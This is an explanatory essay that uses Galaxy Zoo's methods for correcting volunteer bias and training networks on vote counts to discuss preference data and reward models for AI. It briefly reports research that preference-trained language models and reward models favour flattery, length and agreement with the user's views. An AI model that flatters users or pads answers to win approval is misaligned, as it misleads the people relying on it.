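In the original Galaxy Zoo, volunteers recorded which way each spiral turned. The clean sample contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones, more than seven standard deviations from an even split. If the imbalance was real, the universe had a preferred direction, contrary to a basic assumption of cosmology. In *Galaxy Zoo: The large-scale spin statistics of spiral galaxies*, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) put one black-and-white copy and two mirrored copies of each of 91,303 images on the website.

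A clockwise spiral turns anticlockwise in a mirror, so a real excess would have changed sides. It did not:

| Average share of votes | Clockwise | Anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white copies | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Mirrored copies | 5.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers also took a random sample of galaxies and counted those with a clear direction. There were 839 clockwise and 923 anticlockwise spirals before mirroring. When they counted only galaxies with a clear direction both before and after mirroring, 739 of each remained.

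Volunteers in general clicked "anticlockwise" more often, so removing a few of them would not have solved the problem. Land and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was human vision or the design of the website. They compared only votes from the same period, because voting habits changed detectably from month to month, especially when a newsletter brought a surge of visitors. A developer who tests altered responses should likewise collect votes on both versions at the same time.

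According to *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding* (2016), the extra anticlockwise votes came from the elliptical and edge-on categories, not from volunteers mistaking clockwise spirals for anticlockwise ones. Volunteers were apparently more likely to report any direction when the arms wound anticlockwise, so a vote cut-off for clear spirals selected more of those galaxies. A developer who keeps only response pairs with a clear majority vote could create the same kind of bias. If annotators agree more often when the better response is also longer, the filter will keep too many such pairs.

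### Making nearby galaxies look distant

In the GZ Hubble campaign, astronomers could not assume that distant galaxies had the same mix of shapes as nearby ones. Galaxies at a redshift of 1 appear as they were about 6 billion years after the Big Bang, when many were still forming. Fewer votes for spiral arms might mean that the images were worse or that the arms had not yet formed.

Willett, Galloway and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo: Morphological Classifications for 120,000 Galaxies in HST Legacy Imaging*, used artificial images to separate the effect of distance from real differences in shape. They took 288 nearby galaxies and used software to simulate how each would look to the Hubble telescope at redshifts between 0.3 and 1. Volunteers classified the resulting 6,624 images in the usual way. One galaxy's featured fraction fell from 0.90 in the nearest version to 0.23 in the most distant,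 although its real shape was the same.

From these falls the team derived a formula to estimate the featured fraction that a galaxy at redshift z would have had at 0.3:

corrected fraction = 1 − (1 − observed fraction) × e^(−(z − 0.3)/ζ)

The constant ζ sets the strength of the correction and is about 0.8 for a fairly bright galaxy. At a redshift of 0.7, an observed fraction of 0.40 becomes 0.64. But the formula would also turn a fraction of 0 into about 0.40, so the team had to decide where to stop using it.

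They tested this on 3,449 of the artificial images. In 49 per cent of cases, votes on the distant version were a good guide to votes on the nearer one. In another 49 per cent they were not, because a low featured fraction could belong either to an elliptical or to a spiral whose arms were no longer visible. Since no correction can recover detail missing from an image, the catalogue treats the observed fraction for real galaxies in that position as a lower limit and gives a range of possible values.

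The share of real galaxies that the team could correct is unclear. The paper's text gives 17 per cent of those beyond redshift 0.3, but the counts in its table imply about 30 per cent. The team corrected votes only for the first question, because too few volunteers reached the later ones.

The campaign included other altered images. For 3,927 galaxies, the team made one copy with faded colours and another with red and blue exchanged, to test whether colour influenced the votes. They also added artificial bright points to the centres of 96 galaxies, because the glow around an active black hole can look like a bulge.

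### When a correction is justified

These methods all need a variable that does not change the right answer, or changes it in a known way. Mirroring an image meets this condition exactly. Using software to make a galaxy look more distant meets it if the software imitates the telescope well. Real distance meets it only if the galaxies themselves have not changed, an assumption astronomers have to justify.

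*Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* did not correct its votes for redshift, although distant galaxies were more likely to appear smooth. Most of its galaxies had redshifts between 0 and 1, too wide a range to assume that similar galaxies had the same mix of shapes throughout. Redshift estimates were also missing for about a fifth of the images. The team published the uncorrected votes with a warning about the bias.

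A variable that biases votes can also be real evidence. Volunteers tend to report mergers between unrelated galaxies that look close together, but closeness is also a real sign of a merger. According to Willett and colleagues, Casteels and others dealt with this in 2013 by estimating how much of the merger vote comes from appearance alone. They took the average vote for pairs that only look close, because one galaxy is far behind the other, and subtracted it from the average for pairs that really are close. If the averages were 0.3 and 0.5, only 0.2 would count as evidence of real interaction. The method works for averages but is hard to apply to a single pair, so the Galaxy Zoo 2 catalogue leaves this bias uncorrected.

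### Train first, correct afterwards

Developers who have measured a bias can correct the votes before training a network, or train on the original votes and correct the predictions. In *Probabilistic Morphology through Bayesian CNNs and Active Learning*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues argue for correcting the predictions. The original votes describe what volunteers saw in the image, while corrected vote fractions estimate the galaxy's true shape, which the image may not show.

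Two nearly identical blurry images can each have a featured fraction of 0.40, even though one shows a nearby galaxy and the other a distant one. The correction leaves the nearby galaxy's fraction unchanged but raises the distant galaxy's to 0.67. A network given only the images cannot predict both numbers, so it will predict a value in between. If it learns 0.40 for both, the astronomers can apply the right correction factor to each prediction later.

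This reason is weaker for reward models, because the length of a response is visible in its text and a network could learn corrected labels. But keeping the original votes also lets developers revise the correction later. Hart and colleagues replaced the first Galaxy Zoo 2 correction without asking volunteers to vote again. A developer who had kept only corrected labels, and later found that the correction had gone too far, would have to recover the original labels or retrain on new ones.

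### Five features of AI responses

Length, position, formatting, tone and flattery can all influence people who compare responses, but only position is always irrelevant to quality.

| Feature | When it is a real merit | A test | Nearest Galaxy Zoo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | Never | Swap the two responses | Mirror images |
| Length | When the extra text is useful | Add padding without new information | Artificial distance |
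| Formatting | When it helps the reader | Remove headings and bold type, keeping the words | Faded or exchanged colours |
| Confident tone | When the evidence justifies it | Reword the same claims with more or less certainty | Faded or exchanged colours |
| Flattery | Agreement is a merit when the user is right, and encouragement sometimes is | Add a compliment, or reverse the opinion that the user states | Added bright centre, or mirror images |

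Position bias is the easiest shared error to correct. Suppose response A gets 28 of 40 votes when it appears on the left and 20 of 40 when it appears on the right. Averaging the two vote shares gives 0.60, and position no longer favours either response. A developer who collects only one vote per pair can choose the order at random. Individual labels will still contain the bias, but over many pairs it will not favour better or worse responses.

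Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, ranks the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms to the model for differences in length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect on votes. After the adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

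This correction has the same mathematical form as the one in Galaxy Zoo 2, because adding a term to the difference between two scores multiplies the odds by a constant. It also has the same weakness. Longer answers may win partly because they are more complete, in which case the model treats some real merit as bias. Astronomers would make the same mistake if they forgot that the most distant galaxies in a survey really are more often elliptical.

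A padding experiment would avoid this, as the unrelated pairs did for mergers. Suppose people choose a padded copy over the original 60 per cent of the time, odds of 1.5. If a longer response then beats a shorter one by 30 votes to 10, its odds are 3. Dividing by 1.5 gives odds of 2, or about 67 per cent of the vote, so the longer response still wins but by less. A developer who had already trained a reward model on the original votes could make the same correction by subtracting ln 1.5, or about 0.41, from the longer response's score. This correction is right only if padding affects people as much as the same amount of useful text does. The developer would also need to check for overcorrection, which would make the reward model favour answers that are too short.

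In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models produce responses that varied in assertiveness, and found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written response that did so over a correct one. Developers can't simply penalise agreement, because the user may be right. Someone has to know the correct answer to tell flattery from justified agreement.

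Reward models can also have biases that people do not share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60 per cent of cases, and their preferences conflicted with people's in about 40 per cent. The features' average correlation was slightly negative with human preference (−0.12) but positive with a strong reward model's choices (0.36). Developers therefore need to run these tests on people as well as on the trained model, because correcting people's votes for a bias they do not have will introduce an error.

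### Rewording the item

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how ratings change when a prompt's wording changes but its meaning stays about the same. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of the 281 cases where one person had rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

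This resembles the mirror test, but the two reactor prompts do not ask for exactly the same thing, so a careful person might rate them a little differently, though hardly by 100 points. In a smaller survey with minimal changes of wording, about 13 per cent of annotators still gave inconsistent scores.

Large differences can also arise without a shared bias. If half the annotators rate the first wording higher and half rate the second higher, the errors largely cancel in the average. In the mirror test, by contrast, the average leaned one way. Ghafouri and colleagues did find one directional difference, with the less consistent half of the annotators rating harm about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But consistent annotators can still be wrong, since someone who always overrates harm would pass a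 consistency test.

Annotators can also rate the same response differently each time they see it. In PRISM, the dataset of feedback from 75 countries, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. A developer who tests how padding or a compliment affects ratings should therefore ask some people to judge the unaltered response twice, to measure how much their ratings change without any edit.

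## Training a network on vote counts

Galaxy Zoo's neural networks learn to predict the volunteers' votes from the image alone. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions fit the votes less well. The choice of loss determines whether a vote fraction from 40 people counts for more than the same fraction from four.

### From squared error to counting votes

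In 2014 a public competition, the Galaxy Challenge, invited people to predict the volunteers' votes on about 62,000 Galaxy Zoo 2 images. Sander Dieleman won with a convolutional neural network, which learns useful visual patterns from the training images. According to *Galaxy Zoo Evo*, this entry introduced such networks to astronomy. Dieleman and two colleagues published the method in 2015.

Their network predicted vote fractions, and its loss was the squared error:

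loss = (predicted fraction − observed fraction)²

This keeps the split of the votes, which a majority label would throw away, but ignores how many people voted. Suppose 3 of 4 volunteers call one galaxy smooth, 30 of 40 call another smooth, and the network predicts 0.50 for both. The squared error is 0.0625 in each case, although 40 votes are much better evidence than 4.

In 2020 Walmsley, Smith and colleagues replaced the squared error with a loss that uses the counts. If each volunteer votes "smooth" with probability p, the probability that exactly k of N volunteers do so is

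P(k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the N people vote "smooth". The network's output, f, is its estimate of p, and the best output is the one that makes the recorded votes most probable. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and C(N, k) drops out because it doesn't depend on f. A minus sign then makes the most probable case the one with the smallest loss:

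loss = −[k log f + (N − k) log(1 − f)]

(The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) The slope of this loss shows how strongly one galaxy pulls on the network's output:

slope = N × (f − k/N) / (f(1 − f))

The slope is zero when f equals k/N, so 3 votes of 4 and 30 of 40 both pull the output towards 0.75. For a given f and k/N, the slope is also proportional to N. When f is 0.50, it is −4 for the galaxy with four votes and −40 for the galaxy with 40. The larger count should have more influence because it is stronger evidence. A count of 3 out of 4 is only 1.7 times as probable if p is 0.75 as it is if p is 0.50, while a count of 30 out of 40 is about 187 times as probable.

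### The typical volunteer

The output f is the probability that a volunteer picked at random would give a certain answer about the image, not the probability that the answer is right. If 40 per cent of volunteers would report a bar in a blurry picture, the network should output 0.40 whether or not the galaxy has one. A network trained this way also learns any bias the volunteers share, which is why the team applies its distance correction afterwards.

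Walmsley, Smith and colleagues converted the images to greyscale before training to remove a cue that might have created a new bias. Most ellipticals are red, so a network trained on colour images could learn to classify red galaxies as smooth without using their shape. Astronomers who used its predictions to study how shape relates to colour would then partly be measuring this shortcut. A reward model might similarly learn to score responses by their length, but developers have no equally simple way to remove length from a response.

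On 2,500 test galaxies, the network's typical error (root mean square) was 0.10 for the fraction of volunteers who voted "smooth" and 0.15 for the fraction who reported a bar. Bars were harder to predict partly because few volunteers reach the question about them. The team had to leave out galaxies with fewer than ten votes on that question, because networks trained on all the galaxies learned nothing.

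### When the network should be unsure

The binomial loss worked less well for vote fractions close to 0 or 1. Suppose that 4 of 40 volunteers report spiral arms. If the network predicts a fraction of 0.01, the formula gives these votes a probability of 0.06 per cent. Lowering the prediction by 0.009, to 0.001, makes them about 7,200 times less probable. In the middle of the range, the same change hardly matters. Moving the prediction from 0.500 to 0.491 lowers the probability of 20 votes out of 40 by less than 1 per cent. A few unexpected votes on an apparently obvious galaxy can therefore have a very large effect on training.

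A network that predicts a single number also cannot show how uncertain it is, since f and N fix the whole range of likely vote counts. The 2020 networks were overconfident as a result. According to its own probabilities, a single network should have predicted the bar fraction to within 0.02 for 92 per cent more galaxies than it did. Averaging 30 versions of the network, each with random parts switched off, reduced this excess to 46 per cent. For a margin of 0.20, the excess fell from 23 to 12 per cent.

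In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, the network instead outputs a range of plausible values for p. For a question with two answers it produces two positive numbers, α and β, which define a beta distribution centred on α/(α + β). The larger the two numbers, the narrower the range. The probability of the votes is then an average of the binomial formula over every possible p:

P(k) = ∫ Binomial(k | p, N) × Beta(p | α, β) dp = C(N, k) × B(k + α, N − k + β) / B(α, β)

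The integral runs from p = 0 to p = 1. (The paper prints it as running over α and β, which must be a slip.) B is the beta function, which a computer can evaluate directly, and the loss is −log P(k). Three outputs with the same centre of 0.75 lead to quite different predictions for 40 volunteers:

| Network's output | Expected votes for "smooth", with one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| f = 0.75 (binomial) | 30 ± 2.7 |
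| α = 75, β = 25 | 30 ± 3.2 |
| α = 3, β = 1 | 30 ± 8.1 |

The extra width also makes the loss less severe near 0 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 99, the centre is 0.01, as in the spiral arm example, but the probability of 4 votes out of 40 is 0.45 per cent, about seven times as high as before.

The width of this distribution measures the uncertainty in the network's prediction, not how much the volunteers disagree. If α and β are both 50, the network predicts with fair confidence that volunteers will split about evenly. If both are 1, every vote fraction is equally likely, so the prediction gives no useful information about the galaxy.

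For questions with more than two answers, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the beta distribution and has one number per answer. The multinomial distribution likewise replaces the binomial:

P(k₁, k₂, …) = ∫ Multinomial(k | p, N) × Dirichlet(p | α) dp

The total loss is the sum of −log P over all the questions. If no volunteer reached a question for a galaxy, that question adds nothing to the loss, so one network can learn to answer all the questions using every galaxy. Learning them together also helps because the questions are related. For example, a network that can recognise spiral arms can more easily learn to count them.

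The team restricted each number to between 1 and 100. Values below 1 would give a distribution with peaks at both ends, meaning that either nearly everyone or nearly nobody will choose an answer. The team considered this implausible for galaxies, but it might be plausible for an AI response with a well-hidden error, which either most annotators will notice or most will miss.

The newest version is simpler. In *Galaxy Zoo Evo*, the network outputs one probability for each answer, and the loss is

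loss = −(sum over all questions and answers of votes × log predicted probability)

The sum covers every campaign. For two answers this is the binomial loss again, so galaxies with more votes still have more influence, but the network no longer outputs a separate measure of its uncertainty. The best design tested had a typical error of 0.084 in the vote fractions, compared with 0.096 for an older design. These averages look better than they should, because hardly anyone ever votes for one or three spiral arms, and any network can predict that.

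### How good the predictions are

*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* reports the most detailed tests. The team tested the network on 11,346 galaxies with at least 34 votes each. They counted a prediction as accurate if the network's top answer to a question was also the volunteers' most common answer, and included a galaxy only if at least half of its volunteers had reached that question. They also calculated accuracy for just the "confident" galaxies, where one answer had more than 80 per cent of the votes.

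| Question | Accuracy on all relevant galaxies | Accuracy on confident galaxies | Confident galaxies as a share of relevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk seen from the side? | 98.7% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Smooth or featured? | 93.5% | 99.97% | 31% |
| Spiral arms? | 93.5% | 99.2% | 71% |
| Merger? | 88.0% | 99.9% | 27% |
| Size of the bulge | 84.2% | 100% | 8% |
| Bar? | 81.9% | 99.5% | 19% |
| Number of spiral arms | 77.4% | 98.6% | 33% |

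The paper's headline accuracy of about 99 per cent applies only to galaxies on which the volunteers were confident. For the question about bulge size, this excludes 92 per cent of the relevant galaxies. The lower figures are not entirely due to flaws in the network, since even a perfect network would often fail to predict the winner of a nearly even vote.

Comparing vote fractions avoids this problem. The predictions were typically within 0.10 of the volunteers' fractions and as accurate as asking 5 to 15 volunteers, depending on the question. These results are the more relevant ones for preference data, where people often disagree.

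The team also tested whether the network's uncertainty estimates were accurate. If its predictions are well calibrated, a range that should contain the true vote count 80 per cent of the time will do so for 80 per cent of galaxies, and likewise for any other percentage. The expected and actual percentages matched very closely for the two questions with only two answers, about edge-on disks and spiral arms. The paper does not report this test for questions with more answers.

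Finally, they repeated an earlier study that had found no strong link between the size of a galaxy's bulge and how tightly its arms are wound, contrary to the traditional view. They found the same result using the volunteers' votes for 5,378 galaxies and using the network's predictions for 43,672.

### New questions and a new telescope

A network that predicts a typical volunteer's answers can also update old data. When the team changed the answer choices for the bar and merger questions in 2017, volunteers had already classified 92,960 galaxies in the two previous campaigns. The team trained the network on votes from the new decision tree and ran it on the old images to estimate how volunteers would have answered the revised questions.

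A developer who rewords a question for annotators could do the same, collecting new votes on some pairs and predicting the rest. This method worked for galaxies partly because the old and new images came from the same survey. Responses from last year's language model may differ in many ways from this year's, so the developer should check the predictions against new votes on a sample of the old pairs.

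Adapting a network to a different telescope is harder. For the Euclid space telescope, the team started from Zoobot, a set of networks already trained on about 100 million volunteer answers to questions about other telescopes' images. Zoobot summarises each image as a list of numbers. The team left the layers that produce this list unchanged and trained only a new final layer, which turns the list into predicted votes on the Euclid questions. This needs far less data than training a whole network, so five votes each were enough for most of the training galaxies.

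*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* reports the network's results on the 3,500 test galaxies, each meant to get 25 votes. For galaxies with confident classifications, the network's accuracy was over 99 per cent on 7 of the 13 questions and at least 95 per cent on the rest. Its typical error in predicting a vote fraction ranged from 0.04 for edge-on disks to 0.17 for galaxies with two spiral arms. Volunteers spent one month labelling images for the first version of the network, whereas earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues had appeared three and a half to five years after the telescope data.

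*Galaxy Zoo Evo* directly tests how much votes from earlier campaigns help. One network had a lower loss on new Euclid galaxies when it was trained on those votes before being adapted to Euclid (2.150) than when it was adapted directly after training on ordinary photographs (2.225). Two other designs also did better with the earlier votes, though one improved only slightly.

Nearly half of the galaxies in the larger Euclid catalogue, 184,395 of them, are fainter or smaller than any that volunteers saw. The team found that the predictions for these galaxies looked about as good as those for the rest, but gave no accuracy figure because it had no votes to compare them with.

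### A reward model's loss has one vote

Reward models already use a version of Galaxy Zoo's binomial loss. Let f be the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that an annotator prefers response A to response B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log f, which is the binomial loss with N = 1 and k = 1. The last step of training can also be much the same as Zoobot's. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, a simple reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model produces for it. Fitting those weights is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists of numbers.

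The formula could stay the same if 40 people judged each pair of responses, but preference data usually don't include that many votes per pair. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* excluded galaxies with only one or two votes from training because the team didn't expect them to add much. The same standard would rule out most preference data, although a reward model can partly make up for having one vote per pair by learning from many similar pairs.

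When a pair does have several votes, the developer has to choose what to train on. Suppose that 3 of 4 annotators prefer A:

| Training target | Loss for the pair | What the target leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label: "A wins" | −log f | The split and the number of votes |
| Soft label: 0.75 | −0.75 log f − 0.25 log(1 − f) | The number of votes |
| Separate votes: "A" three times, "B" once | −3 log f − log(1 − f) | Which annotator cast which vote |

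A soft label is a training target that records the share of votes each answer received, instead of only the most popular answer. It has the same weakness as the squared error used in 2015, because 3 votes out of 4 and 30 out of 40 both become 0.75 and count equally. Training on each vote separately is equivalent to using Galaxy Zoo's binomial loss.

The choice of label also affects how far apart the scores end up. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's score and the other score grows, so training always widens it. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is smallest when the gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and a larger gap increases it.

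### Majority labels against soft labels

The cleanest comparison uses photographs instead of preferences. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained the same network on different targets, using 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles that many people had labelled. They measured how well it predicted the full split of people's labels, with a penalty that is lower for better predictions. The penalty was 0.73 after training on majority labels and 0.51 after training on soft labels. Accuracy at naming the object rose only from 85.7 to 86.9 per cent, so most of the benefit was in predicting how people's labels would split.

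When each picture had only a few labels, another method worked better than soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained the network on one person's label for each picture, switching to the next person's label on each new pass through the data. With 10 labels per picture, the penalty was 0.54 for this method and 0.58 for soft labels. Its average penalty was also lower with 5, 25 and 50 labels, and its advantage tended to be larger for pictures whose few labels misrepresented what most people thought. A soft label from a handful of people is noisy, and perhaps the network fits it too exactly when it gets the same number on every pass. The researchers made only five runs for each setting, so this result is tentative.

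The results for reward models are less consistent. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on several datasets in which more than one annotator had judged each pair. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, along with cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct choice a low probability.

| Training data | Size of model (parameters) | Accuracy: soft labels | Accuracy: majority labels | Cross-entropy: soft | Cross-entropy: majority |
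|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Soft labels did not reliably help the models pick the better response. On MultiPref, the smallest model did worse than guessing when trained on soft labels, and the 3-billion-parameter model was also more accurate with majority labels (75.9 per cent, against 71.7 with soft labels). The 8-billion-parameter models did better with soft labels on both datasets. Soft labels improved cross-entropy by more, and more consistently, except on HelpSteer2, where the two kinds of label gave similar results. This is consistent with how the losses work, because training on majority labels pushes a model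 towards near-certain predictions, and cross-entropy penalises those heavily when they are wrong.

On PPE-P, a test made up of people's choices between responses, the 8-billion-parameter models differed in accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. Always predicting 50 per cent would give a cross-entropy of 0.69, and lower is better. After training on MultiPref, the model beat this baseline with soft labels (0.66) but did worse with majority labels (0.91). After training on HelpSteer2, the order reversed, with 0.73 for soft labels and 0.67 for majority labels.

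Two choices in the study may have weakened the soft labels. Fang and colleagues discarded every evenly split pair, which removed the clearest examples of disagreement. Their loss function also didn't account for how many people judged each pair, which matters most for HelpSteer2, where that number varies.

### What a gap between scores means

Soft labels shrink the gap between two scores, a side effect that matters once the scores become rewards. This happens because the Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote only by bringing the two scores closer together. Fang and colleagues confirmed that their models gave smaller gaps after training on soft labels than on majority labels.

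Suppose that 39 of 40 annotators prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one. The score gap that fits these votes is ln 39, or 3.7. On a medical question, 24 prefer a response that tells the user to see a doctor, and 16 prefer one that gives home remedies. The fitted gap is ln(24/16), or 0.4. A language model trained on these scores gains about nine times as much reward from correcting the spelling as from recommending the doctor, even if every annotator thinks the medical question matters far more. The gap reflects how predictable people's choices are, which depends on both how much each person cares and how much people disagree.

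Equal scores are also ambiguous, because they may mean that all annotators find responses A and B equally good, or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

Galaxy Zoo eased a similar problem by offering separate answers for strong and weak bars. Annotators can likewise record whether one response is much better or only slightly better than another. But a standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent the difference between a mild preference and a divided vote.

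### Predicting the spread of opinion

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each response two numbers instead of one, a mean for how good annotators find it on average and a variance for how much their opinions differ. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a bell curve, which the researchers divided at fixed points. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training makes the area under each part of the curve match the share of annotators who gave the corresponding answer.

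This separates the two meanings of equal scores. If the means are equal and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90 per cent of annotators will call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that only 13 per cent will call it a tie, while about 31 per cent will significantly prefer the first response and about 31 per cent the second.

Zhang and colleagues compared this model with standard reward models trained on majority labels and on separate votes. They measured how often each model agreed with individual annotators and how well it distinguished pairs that annotators strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. On the second measure, a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

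| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting disagreement, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting disagreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| One score, separate votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

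Training on separate votes, the closest match to Galaxy Zoo's method, did not help the standard models detect disagreement. Their results were slightly below 0.5, the level of guessing, because they tended to put the scores a little further apart on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Models that predicted a mean and variance did better, with no loss of accuracy, but their result of 0.62 is still much closer to guessing than to perfect detection. On HelpSteer2, models that predicted the full split of the ratings detected disagreement best but were slightly less accurate.

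Part of the reason may be that a reward model's predictions depend on one another. A galaxy network can output 0.50 for a single image, but a standard reward model can predict an even split only by giving two responses equal scores, and what it learns about each response also affects its scores for similar ones. MultiPref also has less data, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, while the DECaLS network learned from about 250,000 galaxies with at least three volunteers each, and often 40. Nobody knows yet how well a reward model would predict disagreement if trained on that many votes.

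Reward models also seem to work least well where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores matched human ratings notably less closely when people's ratings of a response varied widely. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an average of widely varying ratings is harder to predict.

Other researchers have gone further and predicted the whole range of judgements. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to predict the distribution of people's judgements, and treats disagreement as something to learn instead of an error to remove. A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents two opposing camps badly. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several peaks, and it did so more often when annotators' ratings of a response were more divided.

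Models with a variance have an added problem when the data record only which response won. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the votes cannot determine which version is right. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs solve this, because doubling everything would turn ties into slight preferences. Fang and colleagues solved it with extra labels recording whether a response is above a low standard of quality and whether it is above a high one.

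After training on MultiPref with these labels, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 78.3 per cent using a mean and variance alone and 72.6 per cent using a single score with soft labels. Much of this gain may not come from describing disagreement better. The extra labels came from another reward model, which scored 93.1 per cent on RewardBench by itself, so the new model may simply have learned from a more accurate one.

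## What counts as the right answer

A network that predicts votes perfectly will repeat any mistake that most voters make. Galaxies have real shapes, but the astronomers who ran Galaxy Zoo rarely knew them, so they could rarely check whether the votes were right. This weakens an obvious objection to using the method on AI feedback, which is that astronomers can check votes about galaxies but nobody can check a preference.

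### Four possible targets

A lenticular galaxy has a disk, like a spiral, but no spiral arms. Seen face-on, the disk can be so smooth that nothing in the image gives it away. A vote on such a galaxy could be right about one thing and wrong about another, and so could a vote on an AI's medical advice:

| Target | A face-on lenticular galaxy | An AI's answer about a drug |
|---|---|---|
| The physical fact | It has a disk | The dose is safe, or it isn't |
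| An expert's reading | Probably lenticular, perhaps elliptical | A doctor finds the dose reasonable |
| What a typical annotator would say | "Smooth" | "Looks correct" |
| What a person prefers | Of no use to astronomers | She would rather get this answer than another |

Willett and colleagues found about 700 galaxies that volunteers called smooth but an expert had classed as lenticular or as borderline between lenticular and spiral. Most were face-on with prominent bulges. The volunteers had described the images correctly, although they were wrong about the galaxies' physical structure. In their paper on the GZ CANDELS campaign, Simmons, Lintott and colleagues (2016) say they expect this. The campaign's first question for volunteers concerns only appearance, so a lenticular galaxy belongs under "smooth" when its disk is invisible and under "features or disk" when the disk is visible from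 the side.

Galaxy Zoo's networks learn what a typical volunteer would say. For training, Walmsley and colleagues write in *Galaxy Zoo Evo*, "we only need volunteers to be self-consistent". They are right about training, because a network can learn useful patterns from consistent answers even if an astronomer would dispute them. But anyone who uses the predictions to count disks also needs the votes to reflect the galaxies' physical structure.

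### What the astronomers knew

The galaxies in GZ CANDELS are very distant, and Simmons and colleagues say they do not know the true classification "for even a modest fraction of the sample". They could check only whether an object was a star or a galaxy, because software can measure whether light comes from a point or from something larger. They used this to pick out 263 bright stars and 29,996 galaxies, and scored each volunteer on them. A volunteer gained a point for recognising a galaxy, lost a point for mistaking a star for a galaxy or the reverse, and got nothing for recognising a star. A score of ten multiplied the weight of a volunteer's vote on the first question by about 1.6, and a score of minus ten multiplied it by about 0.4.

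Even this answer key depended partly on the votes, because the team kept the sample of galaxies clean by removing any object that more than 65 per cent of volunteers had called a star or artifact. For every question after the first, the team had no answer key and weighted volunteers by their agreement with the consensus.

Professional astronomers decided by majority vote the expert labels that the SWAP program used to assess Galaxy Zoo 2 volunteers. Beck and colleagues asked 15 astronomers, some of them from the Galaxy Zoo team, the same question that the volunteers had answered, and at least five looked at each galaxy. To measure SWAP's accuracy, the researchers used the volunteers' majority vote as "ground truth", adding that "this is, of course, subjective".

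Walmsley and colleagues go further in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* and say that many ambiguous galaxies "do not have a meaningful 'correct' answer". This is plainly true of some questions. A bar can be so short and faint that whether it counts depends on how astronomers define a bar, even if they know the position of every star in the galaxy.

### Volunteers and professionals

The most cited figure for the volunteers' accuracy comes from Galaxy Zoo 2, where Willett and colleagues reported that at least 90 per cent of classifications agree with those of professional astronomers. The agreement is strongest for a galaxy's overall type, strong bars and the curvature of spiral arms. The detailed comparisons give more mixed results.

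One of the two expert catalogues Willett's team used is Nair and Abraham's, for which a single astronomer, Preethi Nair, classified black-and-white images. A majority of volunteers reported a bar in 94 per cent of the galaxies where she found a strong bar, 80 per cent of those where she found an intermediate one, and only 32 per cent of those where she found a weak one. A majority also reported a bar in 6 per cent of the galaxies she called unbarred. Willett's team examined those galaxies and concluded that almost all of them had bars. The team was judging its own project, but the result suggests that some of the disagreements came from the expert's mistakes.

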